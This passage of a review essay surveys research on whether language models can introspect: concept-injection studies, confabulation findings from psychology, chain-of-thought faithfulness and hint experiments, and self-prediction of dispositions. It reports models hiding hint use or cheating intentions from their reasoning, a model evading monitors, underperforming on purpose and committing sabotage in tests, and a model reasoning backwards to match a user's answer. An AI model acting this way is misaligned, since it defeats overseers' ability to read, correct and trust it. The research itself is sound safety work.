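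These rates are much higher than Claude's 20 percent, but Lindsey counted only trials in which the model also named the concept. Qwen did that in at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 percent.

The wrong answers are revealing. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of the time that concept was "apple". Llama's commonest wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 percent. If the models had a dim view of what was in their activations, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. (Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. Asked simply to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent.)

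The models' occasional correct guesses may have come from the injection itself, since injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, whether or not it has recognised anything. Lederman and Mahowald tested this explanation by stopping the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the injected concept far less often when the injection was at middle and late layers. The timing of guesses with the injection left on also fit this explanation. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, perhaps because the injection took time to shift the model from its default guess.

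Lederman and Mahowald also changed what the model appeared to say before the question. It normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok", but they replaced this with the injected word, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. They conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it is.

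### Saying yes to everything

An injection might also make a model more inclined to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. With a strong injection at the earliest layer, it appeared to detect injections with 97.3 percent accuracy, after they corrected for its usual preference for "no". They then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The model's preference for "yes", measured in the scores it uses to choose its next word, rose by 3.19 for the question about injections and by 3.22 for the factual questions, so its apparent success came entirely from this general shift.

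Lindsey had run a similar check on his models and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in their large models, but they then asked questions closer to the injection question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say so of itself. They also looked at a layer and injection strength where Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about another model. Even there, in 29 percent of trials it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains. But a detection rate measured with yes-or-no questions probably overstates how often a model detects injected thoughts.

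Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their small model where the injection was, since a general inclination to say yes can't help a model choose between sentences. They showed it ten sentences and injected a concept while it processed one of them. In the best setting, the model picked the right sentence 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy, against 50 percent by chance. However, accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the concept was injected after the first few layers.

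### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied the internals of the open model Gemma 3 27B to find out how it detects an injection (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They worked with features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can identify and switch on or off individually.

In the layers just after the injection, they found a very large number of features that they call evidence carriers. Each responds more strongly the further the activations move in a particular direction. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to generic text such as interjections. In later layers they found gates, which are features that push the model towards answering "no". When nothing unusual is happening, the gates are active and the model answers "no". An injection activates the evidence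 carriers, which suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes".

To check this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but held the gates at the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They also copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one. The model then claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1 percent of these runs. Naming the concept relied largely on other features in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald had found without examining the model's internals.

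The ability to detect injections comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, have published versions from several stages of training. The version trained to imitate good answers could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

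Macar and colleagues reproduced this step with 5,000 pairs. After training, the model's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. When they trained it on the preferred answers alone, it gave more false alarms. When they shuffled which answer counted as better, the gap between the two rates almost vanished. The subject matter made little difference, since removing any one type of training data left the ability in place. No developer had set out to teach these models to detect injections, and it is still unclear why learning to choose between answers has this effect. Because further training could unintentionally remove the ability, a developer who relied on it would have to test for it again after every round.

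Post-training seems to hide the ability as well as create it. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the activity pattern that drives refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding a small trained component to the network also raised detection by about 75 percentage points, without adding false alarms.

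Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a Qwen model with 32 billion weights answered and what its activations contained. They injected a concept while the model read an earlier part of the conversation, and asked about it later. The model almost always denied that anything had happened. But when they used the logit lens to translate its middle layers into words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, and false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

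It is hard to say whether a model like this lacks self-knowledge or candour. The network contains information about the disturbance, and the right prompt brings it out in the answer, but nothing suggests that the model is concealing it to mislead anyone. An overseer who can read activations would learn more from the middle layers than from the model's denial.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that, with the helpful document, the model's choices carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this result is compatible with the finding that detection ignores content, because an injection can leave a trace that makes one concept more probable without the model having recognised it.

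### When the answer is already in the text

Other experiments ask the model to report on its unaltered activations. These reports are closer to the self-knowledge an overseer would want, but it is harder to show that a correct report is based on those activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must require privileged access, so that cues in the input aren't enough to solve it. They argue that it must also require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another of the model's representations.

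They apply the privileged-access condition to neurofeedback tasks. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a live readout of some signal from her body and learns to control it. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models:

1. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on short descriptions of actions, some of them wrong, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her.
2. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's activations which actions were wrong. Each sentence then had a high or low score on the probe.
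3. They showed the model a series of sentences labelled high or low, and asked it to label a new one.

The model did much better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activations. But a person without access to the activations could also do well by noticing that the sentences in one group described bad behaviour.

Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the right-and-wrong labels before they trained the probe. The probe still measured a definite property of the activations, but its scores no longer matched a human concept. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, the labels came from the main way the activations varied between sentences. A simple classifier matched or beat the model on this version, even though it saw only the input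 embeddings, the numbers a network converts each word into before further processing.

Singh and colleagues got similar results for a task about conflicting beliefs, from a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model that can correctly name Paris as the capital of France is given a claim that the capital is Rome. The experimenters measure how strongly each answer shows up in the model's activations, sort the results into three classes, and ask the model to predict the class from labelled examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time for the true answer and 54 percent for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier scored 50 and 55 percent, though it saw only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome", which gave no sign of a conflict. They suspect that it picked up something as simple as how common the names are.

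Comșa and Shanahan suggested that a model meets their lightweight definition of introspection if it works out its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, from the style of its own output. When Song and colleagues tested this, models asked for a wild sentence tended to report a high temperature even when the real setting was low. The models were judging from the text, as an outsider would, and were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

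These controls show that the models' success was not evidence that they used their activations, because an outsider could do as well with less computation, though the models may still have used them. The result with shuffled labels is more damaging to the case for introspection. The model was given examples of a real quantity in its own network, but it could barely predict that quantity when the meaning of the sentences gave no clue.

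### Strange prompts and strange activations

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it involves privileged access. They object that in Lindsey's experiment "my activations were altered" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model detected.

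To separate them, they added what they call a gaslight condition. They injected nothing and began the prompt with a passage insisting that the model was obsessed with a topic such as sushi and had to mention it in every reply. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, also reported injected thoughts in these trials. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5 percent of them, though it detected only 10.9 percent of the real injections.

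Singh and colleagues also tested the models with "prompt manipulation" as a third option, since they might have chosen the nearest available answer only because they had no way to report a strange prompt. The models still could not reliably distinguish injections from prompt manipulation. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2 percent of the injections but attributed 37.6 percent of them to the prompt. When the prompt was responsible, it reported an injection 17.3 percent of the time and prompt manipulation 27.7 percent. It chose the right cause slightly more often than the wrong one in both cases, but the rates varied widely between concepts, and the differences were too small to rely on.

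Even a model that passed this test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues. Injections might make the activations larger overall, and a network could contain a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, but the rule would not represent the network's state, just as the metal strip in a thermostat does not represent the temperature. Singh and colleagues would be more impressed by a signal if it also responded to other kinds of abnormal processing, if the model used it, for example to hedge its answers, and if it didn't simply follow a crude cue like size.

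The gaslight condition also has a limitation, which the paper acknowledges. Knowing that a thought is present is different from knowing where it came from. A woman with a tune in her head may know which tune it is without knowing whether she heard it on the radio that morning. Similarly, a model could monitor its states well but be poor at tracing them to a prompt or an injection.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) answered some of these criticisms with a harder task. The researchers gave small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a prompt with ten labelled words, and either injected a concept at one of the words or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first thing it output, so it couldn't use its own reply as a clue.

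| Model | Found the right word | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, some of which worked badly. With the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order as labels, Llama reported an injection in 87 percent of the runs that had none. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with concepts chosen at random.

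Two of their controls bear on the dispute. When they replaced one of the ten words in the text with the concept, the models rarely pointed to that word. An odd word was therefore not enough to produce the effect, although it is much less odd than a paragraph about an obsession with sushi. When they injected random numbers of the same overall size as a concept, the models found the right position less often than they would have by guessing, which is evidence against a rule that responds only to size.

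Zou and colleagues traced the answers to small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some influence whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two others in a later layer help select the position. When Zou and colleagues redirected the attention of these later heads to a different word, the model tended to name that word instead.

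They also argue that detecting a change inside oneself is a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it, provided that the report depends on the change, gets its information internally and doesn't merely translate the change into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states as such. Attention heads that are drawn to an unusual position might not qualify, since a network also needs to find unusual words in ordinary text. The two sides now mostly agree about what the models can do, and more experiments of this kind may not settle whether it counts as introspection.

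### From planted disturbances to ordinary states

How far to trust a model's self-reports depends on which internal states it can detect. Concept injection experiments, which add a concept's activation pattern to a network, show that information about the network's internal state can reach its answers without passing through the text. A model with this ability might notice that someone had tampered with its activations. But its developer wants to know about states that arise in normal use, such as an intention to mislead the user, and there is much less evidence that models can detect these.

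An anomaly detector responds to activity that is unusual for the network. If an assistant has learned to flatter its users, the activity behind its flattery is part of how it normally runs, so the detector might miss it, even if it would catch a sudden, uncharacteristic urge to flatter. The same would be true of deception that training had made routine, which is presumably the kind that developers worry about most.

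Models fail to notice many planted disturbances. In Gemma 3 27B, 258 of the 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues tested had detection rates below 32 percent. Opus 4.1 did worse with random vectors than with concepts, noticing none at the strength that worked best for concepts and only 9 in 100 when Lindsey made them four times as strong. A fault that didn't resemble any familiar concept might therefore escape detection even if it had a large effect on behaviour. The planted concepts are also very simple, such as the single word "bread", whereas an intention like "I will hide the failed test unless someone asks about it" combines a plan, a condition and a motive. Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect injected propositions or preferences.

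His experiment on intentions came closest to testing an ordinary state. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. In other trials, he injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations from before the forced answer, and the model became more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting the vector afterwards, while he was asking about the word, had no similar effect. The model seems to have compared the word with what it had been preparing to say, which it had computed in the normal course of answering.

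Attackers sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply to get around its refusals, and a model that can tell its own words from planted ones is harder to manipulate this way. But the injection also led the model to claim an intention it had never had and to make up a reason why "bread" had come to mind.

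## Whether explanations of one's own reasoning are accurate

When Opus 4.1 made up a reason for saying "bread", it was confabulating. To confabulate is to give a plausible explanation of one's own behaviour that does not describe the actual cause, without intending to deceive. If a bank asks an assistant why it turned down a loan application, the assistant can answer candidly and still mislead the bank by confabulating. Psychologists have studied confabulation in healthy people since the 1970s, and some of their methods can be applied to language models.

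### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

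In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide" than students who had not seen that pair. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

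Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain why they did something, they judge what would plausibly make someone behave that way rather than remember what went on in their minds. They base these judgments on theories they have mostly picked up from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be reporting why people generally enjoy parties. If this is right, people should be accurate about themselves when the real cause is obvious, and a stranger should be just as accurate.

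Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a job application whose details varied from reader to reader. Some read that the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and some expected to meet her. They rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Nisbett and Bellows measured each detail's true effect by comparing readers who got it with readers who didn't. Observers who never saw the application guessed what effect each detail would have.

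| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that grades matter, but did no better than guessing on the rest. The observers did just as well on intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the readers and observers made very similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate self-report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues' requirement of privileged access is similar.

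Some of these results have other possible explanations. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right about the main cause, even if the word pair made the final difference. Nisbett and Wilson admit both possibilities and say they deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong. They also accept that people might explain their decisions more accurately if someone interrupted them mid-decision or coached them to pay attention to their thinking.

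As Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, the debate soon stalled because nobody could establish how much introspection had gone into a given report. The psychologist Peter White wrote in 1987 that the original proposal was untestable as it stood. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reply, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared four pairs and settled on the last without knowing why the last one appealed to her. This defence of introspection doesn't help an overseer much. If an AI rejects a job applicant because of her surname and sincerely reports that it weighed her experience, the overseer still needs to know about the surname.

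*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with each option described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. It fell only slightly when the researchers left out people who had relied on a single attribute. Earlier studies may have underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone combines all the attributes into a total score, which only 40 percent of these participants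 did.

Morris and colleagues found that observers were less accurate than the people making the choices, even though the observers saw every choice and earned money for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected both groups to be equally accurate, because a home's size is a plausible reason for renting it. People therefore seem to have some privileged access to how they weigh considerations. They reported less accurately how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as whether they had looked only at the attribute they cared about most. The study concerned sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film, so it doesn't show whether people can detect influences like the position of the stockings.

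### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment could not show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he secretly handed over the other photograph.

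People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) immediately. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26 percent. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces were very different. Most explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations must have been invented, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

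In their 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical model of meaning, and found very few differences. This could mean the explanations of real choices were largely confabulated too. But there are only so many things to say about a face, so someone who remembered her real reasons would probably also mention the eyes and the hair.

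People in choice-blindness experiments may notice the swap but be too polite to say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The 64 participants chose between photographs, and in 8 of 30 rounds the computer showed them the wrong one. Their pupils widened after swaps, including those they didn't report. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants also identified swaps they had not mentioned. If they had noticed all along, they were not being candid, and their made-up reasons were a way of playing along.

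Some evidence points the other way. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that his interviews had ruled out reluctance to speak up as the explanation, and Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it. People's pupils can also react to things they haven't consciously noticed, and people who have just learned about a trick may be too ready to remember having seen through it. Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the original 13 percent detection rate suggests.

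### How a language model says it adds

An experimenter can't open up a shopper to find out why she chose the stockings on the right. With a language model she can get much closer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, including Lindsey, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from features that a person can interpret.
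2. They mapped which features influenced which others while the model did the sum.
3. They suppressed some of those features in the original model, to check that its output changed as the map predicted.

The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other calculated the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

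Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits this case well. The model was trained on many explanations of how people add, and it gave the standard one. A second model given only the sum and the answer would have given the same one, so the explanation fails Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. This could happen because training on text teaches a model to produce correct totals and good explanations of addition, but doesn't require the explanations to match the model's own method.

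This is one example from a fairly small model, and such maps capture only part of what a network does. The model also answered without writing out any working. If it had first written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words to reach the total, and the schoolbook account might have been true.

### Planting a hint

Most recent models write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers have introduced something to influence the answer and checked whether the model mentions it.

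In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the choice. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

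Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint such as a professor's opinion, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. When the hint came from information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, Claude's did so 41 percent of the time and R1's 19 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a planted wrong hint. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases.

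If a model mentions such hints in 25 percent of the cases where it uses them, its explanations are a poor basis for clearing any single answer. They are more useful to an overseer who wants to know whether the model ever follows such hints. If mentions are independent, the chance of seeing none in ten uses is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 percent. At a rate of 2 percent, she would need to read about 150 uses to be as confident.

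The rates are uncertain because, according to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), they vary with the classifier that decides whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds, one classifier might count an acknowledgement and another might not. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in earlier tests three reasoning models were substantially more faithful (more likely to reveal what had influenced them) than ordinary models, though those tests covered only one type of hint. It also cites evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a gap between the thinking text of open-weight models and their final answers. A user who sees only the answer may therefore get a less honest account than an overseer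 who can read both.

### Working on paper

Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 296 on paper writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. Most people would lose their place without them. A chain of thought can work the same way. When it does, it is part of the computation rather than a description of it, so an overseer who reads it learns something about the real process even if the model cannot introspect.

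The design of ordinary language models gives a reason to expect this. A model has a fixed number of layers to use for each word. It can reuse some of what it computed for earlier words, but only by feeding results from lower layers into higher ones, so it eventually runs out of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back in at the first layer.

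Suppose a purchasing assistant has to choose among forty suppliers under a dozen constraints. In its written reasoning, it notes that the cheapest supplier failed a safety test and that the summary will look better without the test results. When its manager later asks why the results are missing, the assistant replies that it was keeping the summary short. That reply may be a confabulation, produced in the same way as the explanation about carrying the 1. The manager can still find out what happened by reading the written reasoning.

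Following a hint such as a professor's opinion takes hardly any calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. This may explain many of the cases in the hint experiments where models used a hint without mentioning it. In 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the idea with hints that a model couldn't use without working something out first. The models then almost always showed in their reasoning that they were using the hints.

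Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the model's written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a crucial step is changed, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a developer can't test a model once and then trust its written reasoning in every case.

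A model's written steps can mislead even when the model does use them. In the study of addition, the Anthropic researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model couldn't compute that cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, multiplied by five and got 4. The researchers looked at its internals and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would fit. The model did multiply 0.8 by five, but a reader could not have told from its answer where the 0.8 came from.

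Training can also teach a model to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. So an overseer can learn most from a chain of thought when the task is too long to do without one, when changing the text changes the answer, and when nobody has trained the model to make the text look good. The model must also use words in roughly the same sense as the overseer.

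### A model that is harder to read

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile". It was somewhat reassuring that models seemed bad at manipulating their own reasoning. On CoT-Control, a test OpenAI had built for this, reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

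GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a news site, reports scores of 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol's at most lengths of output, so the decline isn't only due to Astra writing less.

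Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. These tests show what Astra can do, but are much weaker evidence of what it does unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. One would expect this if Astra still has to write out its longer calculations.

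Models may soon not need to write out their reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which OpenAI's overview does not mention. It lets signals pass through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word, so the model can take more reasoning steps without putting them into text. With enough passes, a model could do the equivalent of a page of working before it wrote anything. An overseer would then have to study the model's activations, or ask it afterwards and risk getting a textbook method instead of the one it used.

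## Whether models know their own dispositions and values

A developer who is about to give an AI system more freedom mainly wants to know its dispositions and values, meaning how it will behave and what it is trying to achieve. The user who asked her assistant whether it would ever deceive her wanted to know much the same thing. Because nobody can look up the right answers, researchers have mostly asked models about dispositions that are easy to check, or trained a new disposition into a model and then asked the model about it.

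### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a feature of their answer to a task without giving the answer itself. For example, a model given a list of animals to continue might have to predict the second letter of the next animal. In other tasks, models predicted whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the more profitable of two options. The models could not reason in writing first. The researchers then set the same task in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against the answer.

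At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task not included in the examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

Any model might have learned this much from the examples, so the researchers also trained models to predict each other's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o levelled off at 35.2 percent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 to 36.6 percent, so the advantage in self-prediction didn't come from one model being more capable. The older GPT-3.5 had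 an advantage of less than one percentage point.

In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new predictions about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

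All these successes involved very short answers. The models could not beat the guessing strategy when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. We would expect this if they work by self-simulation, since a network may be able to work out one word internally but not a page. The training also did not consistently improve the models' results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

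The one test that resembled a safety problem, predicting whether Llama would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", showed no advantage for self-prediction. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A developer could have got the same information from GPT-4o. She could also have asked Llama the question and seen what it did, as Binder and colleagues say of their tasks in general. Self-prediction would be more useful for situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, but these usually involve long sequences of actions, and the models could not even predict their own film reviews.

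### Comparing a model with its near twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) questions what the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o shows. The two models differ in their training data and design, so Llama may have an advantage that any model similar to it would share. A stricter test would compare a model with one nearly identical to it.

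They ran such a test on 21 open models, using grammar:

1. They measured the probabilities that a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". This shows which sentence the model itself would be more likely to produce.
2. They asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable.
3. They checked whether the model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. Some of the other models were near twins, built in the same way but from a different random starting point.

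The models did well on both measures of grammar, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers matched a very similar model's probabilities about as well as they matched its own. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training, so the two sets of results are compatible. We don't know whether a trained model would predict its own behaviour better than a near twin would. There is some evidence that it would, because in the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour, the model's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, even though the two versions were very similar.

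Song and colleagues think models may use different knowledge to write sentences than to answer questions about grammar. If the same is true of honesty, an assistant could give excellent answers to questions about honesty using knowledge that has little influence on whether it lies.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

A model can also learn a new habit from examples and later describe it correctly. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to seek or avoid risk, using only examples of the behaviour. In a new conversation with no examples, the models could then describe which tendency they had. Song and colleagues report that other models in the same study, trained to write insecure code, produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

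Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 tasks in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't use common sense to guess his preferences. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

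After this training, the weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 or higher. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from versions without the training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't guessing from general knowledge. Further training on accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

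A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. A bank could learn from such reports that its assistant gives heavy weight to income, but they would be poor evidence that the assistant gives no weight to surnames.

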